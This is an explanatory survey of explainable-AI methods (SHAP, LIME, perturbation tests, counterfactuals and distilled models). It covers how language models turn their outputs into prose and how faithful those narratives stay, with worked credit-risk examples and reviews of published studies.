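# Language-model explanations built from SHAP, perturbation tests and distilled models, and whether they stay faithful

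## SHAP, perturbation tests, distilled models and what faithfulness means

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. For example, a bank's credit model takes facts about an applicant, called features (income, loan size, savings, credit history), and returns a number such as 0.80, the estimated probability that the applicant will default. The model may be a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees. Nobody can read the reason for the 0.80 directly from the model's internals, so researchers write a second program, an explainer, which queries the model and produces a simpler explanation. This is usually a list of attributions, which are signed numbers showing how far each feature moved that prediction up or down.

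That list is still a column of decimals, and in the last few years researchers have started asking a language model to write it up as a short text. This language model is the narrating model, and its text is a narrative. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) gives a typical example from football, where a model estimates the chance that a team will supply the "Man of the Match". The explainer's table has a row for goals (two, against an average of 1.3, attribution +0.134) and a row for attempts at goal (eight, against an average of 12.3, attribution −0.051). In the narrative, these rows become a couple of sentences explaining that the two goals significantly boosted the team's chances and that the low number of attempts counted against it.

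The reader of the final explanation does not see inside the model and often does not see the table either. Whether the text still matches the table and whether the table was right about the model are separate questions that need different evidence.

### Why not just show the numbers

Some readers understand numerical explanations well enough. In the interview study *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians mostly liked charts of SHAP values, the most popular kind of attribution. Several found the axes unclear at first, and one did not know what a SHAP value was, but a brief explanation cleared this up, and most then called the display intuitive.

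A refused loan applicant has nobody on hand to explain an explainer's raw output. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, printed this output for one credit refusal. It has nine rows, and the top one lists "current account: in debit" with an influence of −0.4091315961509456. The applicant can easily round off the sixteen decimal places but may misread the minus sign, because here it means "towards refusal", while in a table of default risk the same push would carry a plus. The number of features can also be a problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, noted that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to grasp why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

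There is some direct evidence that people struggle to interpret SHAP plots. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked 68 people to play a bank employee looking at SHAP plots of credit decisions. Only 33.8% picked the correct one-sentence summary of why the applicant got a good or poor assessment, and 48.5% correctly answered how a change in two features would probably affect the decision.

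### SHAP, with one example worked by hand

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for the case being explained and its average prediction.

Write $F$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the prediction to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

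$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. The whole formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

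The results always add up. If $\phi_0$ is the base value, meaning the prediction with no feature known, and there are $M$ features, then

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this additivity "local accuracy". They proved that only one additive scheme has local accuracy, gives missing features an attribution of zero, and is consistent. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

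For example, a credit model with two features, loan size and income, might predict a default risk of 0.20 when neither is known, 0.50 when only the large loan is known, 0.30 when only the low income is known, and 0.80 when both are known. The features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| Order | Loan adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, then income | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
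| Income, then loan | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two SHAP values sum to 0.60, which is the full rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

The loan does not change the risk by 0.40 in either row. Separately, the loan adds 0.30 and the income adds 0.10. When both are present, the risk rises by another 0.20, which the formula splits equally between them. A reader who sees only the values 0.40 and 0.20 cannot tell that the features interact, and would be wrong to read 0.40 as the drop in risk from a smaller loan.

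This example needed only four evaluations, but twenty features would need $2^{20}$, a little over a million. Most models also can't run with inputs missing. In practice, explainers therefore estimate SHAP values, for instance by filling in the missing inputs with values sampled from other people's records. A common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent. This is one of SHAP's known weaknesses, since features such as income and loan size clearly aren't independent.

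### LIME, perturbation tests, counterfactuals and distilled models

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a year before SHAP, also gives each feature a weight. It makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, collects the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. A cap on the number of features keeps the formula short. Suppose the fit gives full weight to the complete loan application, half weight to each of the two versions with one feature, and a quarter to the version with none. The loan then gets about 0.43 and the income about 0.23. Added to a starting value of 0.11, these come to about 0.78, while the model's prediction was 0.80. Two sound explainers can therefore give different numbers for the same prediction, and a narrative can only be checked against the numbers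 its writer received.

A perturbation test is more basic. It changes or removes part of the input and records how the prediction changes. Removing the loan lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.30, a drop of 0.50. Removing the income instead lowers it to 0.50, a drop of 0.30. The drops total 0.80, more than the whole rise of 0.60, because each test counts the interaction in full. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature (setting it to zero, blurring it, drawing values from other cases or retraining the model), which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the results into a score. SHAP averages over all combinations of features, whereas the simplest tests remove one feature at a time.

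A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction, and it contains no attributions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have received an offer at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They add that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some things about a person cannot change, and that several different counterfactuals may help more than one. Counterfactual explanations are already close to ordinary speech, which makes them an obvious candidate for a language model to narrate.

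The explainers so far deal with one prediction. A distilled model, or surrogate, covers the model as a whole: it is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that developers train to copy the complex model's outputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, did this by generating a large number of artificial inputs, asking the complex model for its answer to each, and growing a tree on the answers. The natural measure of success is surrogate fidelity, the share of unseen cases in which tree and model agree:

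$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[T(x_j) = f(x_j)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the tree, $f$ the complex model and $n$ the number of test cases. The formula deliberately leaves out the true answers, because a good copy of a poor model reproduces its mistakes, which is useful to someone looking for them. On a dataset about the origin of wines, Bastani and colleagues had a rather poor neural network, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.795 against the truth. Their tree scored 0.913 against the network. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four alternatives to plain trees in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. Each algorithm divides the cases into regions and fits a small additive formula inside each one.

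### Faithful to the explainer, faithful to the model, or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They thought it dangerous to confuse the two, and imagined a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model works. The judge would have been better off with no explanation.

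When a language model narrates an explainer's output, the text can be faithful to that output without being faithful to the model being explained. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, coined "explainer-faithfulness" for the match between the text and the explainer's output. A text lacks it if, for example, it cites a word that was never in the input or reverses the direction of an influence. Even a carefully written text cannot establish whether the explainer got the model right. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure the narrative against the SHAP table, and note that the result carries over to the model only on the assumption that the table is faithful.

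The sentence "The large loan was the main reason for the high risk score" is faithful to the explainer in the worked example, because 0.40 is the larger of the two SHAP values and is positive. But if the bank ran SHAP on last month's version of the model, and the current version ignores loan size and gets its 0.80 from income alone, the sentence still matches the table but is false of the current model. A credit officer would find it plausible in both cases. The officer would probably find "The low income was the main reason" just as plausible, though it contradicts the table and is true of the current model.

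Errors of this sort are hard to spot because the wrong answer often sounds right. In one of Feldhus and colleagues' examples, a classifier had labelled a news item as business. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the explanation and picked out "group" and "growth" as important words. Both sound like business, but they were among the words with the lowest attributions in the item.

Because an explanation can convince people without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness to the model. People who could tell whether an explanation reflected the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also rejected the argument that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people do better at a task. Their counterexample is an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right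 and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Faithfulness to the explainer is easier to check, because anyone with the explainer's table can compare the text with it row by row.

Nor is either kind all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg asked for degrees of faithfulness in place of a verdict. For a narrative, one part of the loss has a simple measure. Feldhus and colleagues define coverage as the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features the text mentions. If $T$ is now the set of mentioned features,

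$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} |\phi_i|}$$

A text about the worked example that mentions only the loan has a coverage of 0.40/0.60, or 67%. In the nine-row credit table from Forrest and colleagues, mentioning only the overdrawn current account gives 40% coverage, and adding the applicant's assets and savings raises it to 70%. Feldhus and colleagues do not recommend aiming for 100%, since a text that reports every score would overwhelm the reader. Coverage measures only which features a text mentions, not what it says about them, so the text about the loan would still score 67% if it wrongly said that the large loan lowered the risk.

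### From templates to prompts

Forrest and colleagues wrote their text with templates, which are fixed sentence patterns that a program fills from the explainer's output in order of influence. According to the text, the account in debit "produced 40% of the whole decision". This figure is its share of the total absolute attribution, rounded up from 39.6%. A template that works properly cannot add a feature or flip a sign. But the prose is stiff, and in this case it mentions all nine variables, which Forrest and colleagues themselves judged too much for the reader.

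Developers next turned to fine-tuned text generators, which are language models trained further on examples of a single task. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei had eight computer scientists describe charts of attributions in their own words. They collected 700 descriptions, kept the 469 that passed a manual check for accuracy, and trained two models, T5 and BART, to produce similar text. They replaced feature names with placeholders such as F4, partly to help the models apply what they learned from one dataset to another. The output was fluent and largely accurate, but a template gives a stronger guarantee of accuracy.

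Martens and colleagues then dropped the training examples. They gave GPT-4, a larger OpenAI model, a description of the dataset, an explanation of how SHAP works and the table of values, and asked for a story of at most eight sentences about the features with the largest absolute values. Prompts like this one also let a model add general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly ask for such knowledge in the form of a short suggestion of why each feature might have mattered, such as that aggressive play is discouraged in football. They count these suggestions under plausibility because they can't be checked against the attributions.

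By the end of 2024, as *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) put it, the question had shifted from whether language models could write such text to whether they could do it reliably. An example printed by Martens and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they could. Their prompt called for a "plausible, fluent story", and the resulting explanation of a refused loan is both, but it says the applicant lives "in their own house" when the table of features above it lists the housing as rented.

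## Turning a table of SHAP values into prose

Most of the process is ordinary programming. A program computes the SHAP values for one prediction, ranks the features by absolute value so that strong downward and upward pushes count equally, and keeps the top few. It then adds the context a reader needs to understand each number and puts everything into a prompt. The language model only writes the text. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Alexandra Zytek, who led the work on Explingo, explains that a language model has fewer chances to introduce errors if it handles only the wording. The numbers usually go into the prompt as text. For example, the system for energy data in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) passes on the type of model, the prediction and a ranked list of features,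 but no images of plots.

### What goes into the prompt

Zytek and colleagues give a small example from house pricing, in which the explainer's output has two rows:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Living area (square feet) | 2,090 | +16,382.07 |
| Second floor (square feet) | 983 | +16,216.99 |

Their prompt has five parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Turn the explanation into readable text for users of the model |
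| Context | The model predicts house prices |
| Format | Feature name, feature value, SHAP contribution |
| Explanation | The two rows above, as plain text |
| Output | The narrative alone, with nothing before or after it |

In the resulting text, the living space "increases the predicted house price" by about 16,400 dollars, and the second floor adds about 16,200. The rounding is sensible, but the dollar unit is a guess because the prompt doesn't specify a currency. In another text about the same living area, the increase is "16382.07 units". Developers who care about the unit should include it in the prompt.

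The football prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used is longer because it also explains what SHAP is, describes the dataset, states the predicted probability, and gives each feature's average and a short description. The descriptions matter because column names can be cryptic, such as "goout" in a dataset on school results, which stands for how often a student goes out. They tried passing on the full table but settled on the four features with the largest contributions to keep the text short. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) keeps this design, in which the text opens with the prediction, explains four features and closes with a summary, all in at most ten sentences.

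The last ingredient is a set of rules on content and style. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give the rules for XAIstories, Martens and colleagues' method. The narrating model has to start with the most important feature, avoid lists, replace category codes with their meaning, and leave out the SHAP values. Leaving out the values makes sense for a risk score, where +0.13 means little to most readers, but less sense for a house price, where the SHAP value is an amount of money.

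### What an average adds

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues put each feature's average over the training set (the cases the model learned from) in the same row as its value, so that the explanation can compare the two. For example, a football team's eight attempts at goal are below the average of 12.3. Without the column of averages, the narrating model can still write that an applicant asked for 3,632 euros, but it has no basis for calling the loan larger than usual, and readers can't check such a claim against the table.

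The prompts in Explingo had no averages, but some of the example texts used comparative words. One example, from a malware-detection task, calls a 74 KB PDF "larger", and another calls a 7 KB file "large". A narrating model that imitates these examples has to guess which sizes count as large.

Including each feature's average also makes the sign of its SHAP value easier to interpret. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that the sign is strongly correlated with whether the feature is above or below its average. Without the average, a narrating model can describe the effect of a low value as the effect of a rising one.

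*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a language model misreading a SHAP value. The paper's prediction model estimates the error rate of a route through an optical network. For one route, the number of spans (sections of fibre) had a SHAP value of −0.0033. Given a plain prompt, the language model wrote that more spans tend to reduce errors. But this route had only six spans, and that low number reduced the predicted error rate. The SHAP value describes the effect of having six spans, not the effect of adding a seventh. An average above six in the same row of the table would have indicated that six was low.

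### Templates, plain prompts and prompts with examples

Cedro and Martens ran several methods on the same credit case. The model rated the applicant a good risk, and the five largest SHAP values were:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 |
| Loan duration | 24 months | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

In the narrative that Cedro and Martens offer as their own illustration, a plus means a push towards bad risk. The size of the loan therefore counted against the applicant, and everything else in the table counted in her favour. This fits the prediction, since the five values add up to −0.09. The texts handled the directions very differently:

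| Method | Credit amount | Age | Housing, duration, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template (TalkToModel) | "positive influence" | "negative influence" | "negative influence" |
| Prompt without examples | towards bad risk | towards bad risk | towards bad risk |
| Prompt with examples (Explingo) | raises "the predicted value" | lowers it | lower it |
| Prompt for a story (XAIstories) | towards good risk | a possible concern | mixed |

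Even a template can mislead readers if nobody defines what a positive sign means. TalkToModel, a dialogue system that fills in fixed sentences, copied every sign correctly, but its template put "positive influence on the prediction" right after stating that the model had predicted good credit risk. Most readers will conclude that the large loan helped the applicant.

Without examples in the prompt, the narrating model got the direction of four of the five factors wrong. It described every factor as pointing to bad risk, although the model being explained had rated the applicant a good risk. With examples, it produced a single accurate sentence that does not explain what "the predicted value" is. The examples were single long sentences, and the narrating model copied their format.

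One case is too little to rank the methods, but it does show that a prompt should define what the sign of a SHAP value means. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do this by giving the narrating model SHAP values for only one of the two possible outcomes and telling it to describe every feature in relation to that outcome.

### Explingo's experiment with examples

Zytek and colleagues tested the effect of examples on a larger scale. They started from four public datasets, on house prices, school results, poisonous mushrooms and PDF malware, and created nine datasets from them by writing example texts in different styles. They ran each of 169 SHAP explanations from these datasets through 13 prompt settings, three wordings without examples and ten combinations of examples, which produced 2,197 narratives. GPT-4o wrote the narratives, and a second GPT-4o prompt, the Grader, scored them. Writing and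 grading together cost about $8.44, or 0.38 cents per narrative.

Some of the examples were hand-written. Others were machine-selected, meaning that the system generated them and kept only those to which the Grader gave full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency and nearly full marks for conciseness. Each measure has a maximum of 4 after weighting. The table shows six of the 13 settings:

| Hand-written examples | Machine-selected examples | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
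|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

Including examples in the prompt greatly improved the style scores, partly because of how those scores are defined. Fluency is measured as similarity to the hand-written examples, and the target length also comes from them, so a narrating model that has never seen them can hardly match them. The wording of the instructions made little difference. The three prompts without examples all scored between 3.9 and 4.0 for accuracy.

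The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Without examples, the Grader accepted every text from the basic prompt. With one, three or five hand-written examples and no others, accuracy fell to between 3.1 and 3.3 because the Grader rejected roughly a fifth of the texts.

Some of those rejections were mistakes by the Grader. It failed a text that correctly reported that a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues also suspect that the Grader marked comparative words as errors because it had no averages to check them against. In the two settings with the best total scores, one of the malware datasets got zero for accuracy and one of the mushroom datasets got 1.76. These two datasets account for almost nine tenths of the accuracy points lost in those settings. But comparative words can't be the whole explanation, because the other malware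 dataset also had "larger" in its examples and scored a perfect 4.0.

Those same two settings reached the 3.80 average, but a zero on one of the nine datasets would limit the average to 3.56 even if the other eight scores were perfect. The nine printed scores average 3.2, about the same as with hand-written examples alone. The 3.80 must therefore leave out the worst dataset or give it very little weight, which may explain the apparent advantage of machine-selected examples.

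Grading doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Zytek told MIT News that the more style guidelines her team added, the more likely the language model was to introduce errors, which the team had to find and fix one at a time. For a developer, the safest reading is that a plain prompt gives accurate but wordy text, and that anyone who adds examples should check the accuracy again.

### Restating the table or adding reasons

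Explingo is meant to restate the table in better English, while XAIstories also add reasons from outside knowledge. Martens and colleagues print a story about a student who failed mathematics, in which a low health score becomes poor health that "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". The explainer had a health score and a SHAP value, but no information about the student's focus. Five data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues complained that the stories rested on assumptions that were not necessarily correct. One described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

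Cedro and Martens defend the narrative form, arguing that a list of features shows people what influenced a prediction but leaves them to work out how the features fit together. They cite research on reading in which connecting words such as "because" shortened reading time and improved memory, while gaps between sentences slowed readers down. They derive four rules for a prompt from this research. The text should have a beginning, a middle and an end, joined by connecting words. It should name the causes and effects behind the prediction, avoid repetitive lists, and use a varied vocabulary with active verbs.

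They also propose seven automatic measures of how narrative a text is. One of them relies on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the order of the sentences matters, shuffling them should make the text harder to predict:

$$\text{continuous structure rate} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

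Their sample narrative scores (22.89 − 15.10)/15.10 = 0.52, and a list-like description of the same case scores 0.40.

Cedro and Martens then compared seven methods on 30 cases from each of six datasets, with GPT-4.1 as the narrating model. The stories generally scored better than the templates on the new measures. The evidence that the four rules help is weaker. Adding them to Explingo's prompt improved the shuffling measure by a statistically significant amount, but the original Explingo texts were single sentences, which can't be shuffled, so they ranked last by default. Compared with Explingo's prompt without examples, the rules made no significant difference on any measure. With only six datasets, the test could have missed a real effect.

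Causal wording also raises scores on the measures, whether or not the causes are real. To show that meaningless text can easily score well on older measures, Cedro and Martens wrote an example with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." It contains seven of their causal markers in 64 words. This ratio of about 0.11, the quantity behind their causal measure, is about four times the 0.026 of their own sample narrative. They acknowledge that they relied on automated measures and did no large-scale test with human readers.

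A SHAP table can support some causal statements about the model, such as "the large loan pushed the score towards bad risk", but not statements about the world, such as "large loans are harder to repay", even if they are true. A prompt that requires causes and effects makes the narrating model more likely to mix the two kinds of statement.

A narrative can also imply an order that the SHAP values don't contain. In the sample narrative, the model starts with the credit amount, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. SHAP averages over all orders in which the features could be added, so no feature comes first.

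Added reasons do the most harm when they make a mistake convincing. In the credit case, the XAIstories text treated the credit amount as favourable to the applicant and explained that a higher-than-average loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability". It also claimed that financial details had influenced the model more than personal demographics. But in the table, age has the second-largest value, almost equal to that of the credit amount, and sex counts as much as the duration of the loan, so the text would falsely reassure someone checking the model for discrimination.

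### Limits on causes, different audiences and interactions

Some newer systems forbid what Cedro and Martens encourage. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke risk to clinicians, patients and data scientists. The explanations for all three audiences start from the same fixed record, which contains the prediction, the SHAP values and the meaning of each feature. The record also includes restrictions on claims about causes, diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. One language model plans the order, tone and cautions for the audience, another writes the text, and a third reviews it. Patients get plain language that avoids alarming them, while data scientists get more detail on the ranks and relative sizes of the SHAP values.

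Musicco and colleagues compared their system with 11 simpler alternatives, using language models as judges and a survey of target readers. The system's texts did best for clinicians and patients. For data scientists, single prompts that took the audience into account did better, so the extra planning and reviewing did not help.

Another approach is to give the narrating model retrieved documents to base its reasons on. The clinical system in *NEURON* (2026) does this and reaches a coverage of 94%. The documents can support a general statement such as "high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke", but they can't show that the predictive model relied on blood pressure for that reason.

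Rezaei and colleagues added SHAP interaction values to the prompt, which show how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the worked example of the loan and the income, the interaction value is the extra 0.20. With that number in the prompt, a narrating model could write that the low income makes the large loan riskier.

Their prompt explains what the sign of a SHAP value means, asks for the two or three most important features, and tells the model writing the text to consult the interaction values if a feature's effect contradicts what an engineer would expect. Two experts rated texts for 40 predictions without knowing which prompt had produced them. On average, they rated the new prompt's texts 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.77 for texts from a plain prompt with only SHAP values. They judged 97.5% of the new prompt's texts correct,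 compared with 96.3% for the plain prompt, a difference of one rating out of 80 per prompt.

The new prompt was also better organised and more detailed than the plain one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the interaction data. The instruction about when to use those data is also too narrow. In the loan example, both features push the risk in the expected direction, so the instruction wouldn't apply and the narrating model could easily leave out the interaction.

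The prompt also includes a request for practical advice. For the route with six spans, the resulting advice is to reduce the number of spans further and use a simpler signal format. Neither suggestion follows from the SHAP values, which describe the route as it is. Finding out what a change would do requires making it and running the model again.

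## Turning perturbation tests and counterfactuals into prose

For the loan in the worked example, a perturbation test produces a short record: "loan size removed, 0.80 before, 0.30 after". A narrating model can turn this into "Without the loan, the predicted risk would be 50 percentage points lower". The sentence compares two runs of the risk model, and anyone with access to that model can check it by repeating them.

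### Why removals and SHAP values differ

The removals and the SHAP values come from the same four predictions, but the numbers don't match:

| | Loan | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Drop in risk when only this feature is removed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Each removal counts the 0.20 interaction in full, while SHAP gives half of it to each feature.

"The loan added 40 points" and "without the loan, the risk would be 50 points lower" are therefore different claims. Both are true, but swapping their numbers would make them false. If a narrating model has only the SHAP table and writes "without the loan, the risk would be 40 points lower", the reader will expect a risk of 0.40, but the risk model gives 0.30.

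Percentages cause a similar problem. SHAP values support the statement that the loan accounts for two thirds of the rise. If a narrating model instead divides the effect of each removal by the total rise, it gets 83% for the loan and 50% for the income, which add up to 133%.

Removals can also make a feature look unimportant. Suppose the model raised the risk to 0.80 if given the large loan, the low income, or both. Removing only one of them would then change nothing, although each feature would have a SHAP value of 0.30. An explanation could correctly say that removing the loan alone makes no difference, but it would not follow that the loan did not matter.

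Even "without the loan" is loose wording. Here it means that the model had no information about the loan size, not that the applicant asked for a smaller loan or none. A narrating model can describe this correctly only if the prompt explains how the tester removed the feature.

With images, the removal is easier to describe. Martens and colleagues used a program that divides a photograph into labelled parts, blurs one part at a time and runs the image classifier again. If the classifier's answer changes, they put the old answer, the blurred part and the new answer into a fixed sentence and give it to GPT-4 with a description of the picture. GPT-4 then writes a story about why the classifier went wrong. The test shows that blurring this part changes the answer but not why, so the reason given in the story is GPT-4's guess.

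### From counterfactuals to advice

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program has to search for a change to the input that leads to a different prediction. Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, used DiCE, a popular program for this. DiCE looks for several changed inputs at once. Each should get the other prediction and stay close to the original, and they should differ from one another so that the user can choose among different ways to change the prediction.

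Their example is a married 41-year-old man with a school education who works 30 hours a week in a blue-collar job. The classifier predicts that he earns less than $50,000 a year. DiCE found five versions of him that the classifier predicts earn more than that. One has a professional degree and works 16 hours, another has a bachelor's degree and works 19 hours, and a third is divorced and has a professional occupation. The last two involve a doctorate, a change of sex and a move to self-employment.

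GPT-4o turned these five rows into advice in three steps. It listed the likely causes of the different prediction, wrote a short program to count how many rows contained each cause, and then wrote the advice, giving the most weight to the most frequent causes. Higher education appeared in three of the five rows, while divorce, self-employment and a professional occupation appeared in one each.

The resulting text reads well but has several errors. It tells the man that divorced people have higher incomes "even with the same education and occupation", but the only row with a divorce also changes the occupation. It suggests that working more hours can help, although both rows that change his hours reduce them. It also omits the change of sex, which matters to anyone checking whether the classifier treats men and women differently.

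The counting step could not catch the error about divorce because it counted one row with a divorce and one row with a professional occupation, without checking whether they were the same row. They were, so the row supports only a joint statement: "If you were divorced and had a professional occupation, and nothing else changed, the model would predict an income above $50,000." Testing whether either change is enough on its own takes two more runs of the classifier, one for each change.

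Fredes and Vitrià tested their explanations with what they call a closed loop. They gave GPT-4o the original case, the explanation and a description of the dataset, but not the counterfactuals, and asked it to write a new case that would get the better prediction. They then ran the classifier on the new case. For 100 people from the Adult income dataset, the new case got the better prediction 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals. The best result came from five counterfactuals and a prompt without examples.

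This shows that the texts usually contain enough advice to change the prediction, but an explanation can pass even if some of its sentences are false. The text about the 41-year-old passed because GPT-4o gave him a bachelor's degree, a professional occupation and self-employment, and left him married. GPT-4o can also draw on general knowledge that professionals with degrees tend to earn more. Fredes and Vitrià did not report how often GPT-4o would have succeeded without the explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation helped.

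Human ratings provide some evidence that language models lose the conditions attached to a counterfactual. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared template answers with GPT answers in conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. For counterfactuals, experts rated the GPT answers 3.68 out of 5 for factual correctness and the templates 4.49. Lay readers rated the GPT answers higher, at 3.77 compared with 3.17 for the templates, though this difference could be due to chance. The study had only 20 raters, and the experts agreed with one another no better than chance on this question, so the exact figures don't mean much.

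### Counterfactuals for graphs

Counterfactuals are harder to describe when the input is a network. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues, 2024) uses Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network assigns each paper to a subject area based on the paper's words and links. One explainer, CF-GNNFeatures, changes a paper's words until the network assigns a different subject, while another, CF-GNNExplainer, deletes links to the same end.

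The narrating models were five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each received a description of the graph before and after the change, and had to fill in a form and write an explanation. Giorgi and colleagues then checked six entries in the form: the paper in question, its new subject, its words before and after, and its neighbours before and after. An entry scored 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. The largest model got these shares right:

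| Entry | Cora, words changed | Cora, links deleted | CiteSeer, words changed | CiteSeer, links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper in question | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| New subject | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Words before | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Words after | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Neighbours before | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Neighbours after | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

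The share of forms with all six entries right can't exceed the lowest number in a column, so at most about half were fully correct, and about a third for deleted links on CiteSeer. The smallest model scored zero on everything, but a larger model was not always better. On Cora, the 7-billion-parameter model identified the paper less often than the 3-billion-parameter model.

These scores cover only the form, not the prose next to it. A model could copy the neighbours correctly and still describe them wrongly, though Giorgi and colleagues assume that a model which fills in the form correctly has also understood the change it describes. They also asked people to rate explanations that had at least five of the six entries right. On Cora, explanations of changed words scored 3.80 out of 5 for overall clarity and coherence, and explanations of deleted links scored 3.00. Because the questions were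 about clarity, these ratings don't show whether the prose was correct either.

All of these models were small, and none had been trained for the task. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) later trained small models specifically to write counterfactual texts and got much better results on tabular data.

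### Letting the language model work out the attributions

In the methods described so far, an explainer does the analysis and the language model writes it up. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) left out the explainer in *In-Context Explainers*, first titled *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*. They made small random changes to a case, recorded how the output of the model being explained changed, and put 16 of these records into a prompt. They replaced the feature names with letters so that GPT-4 had to rank the features by importance from the numbers alone, without using general knowledge about income or crime.

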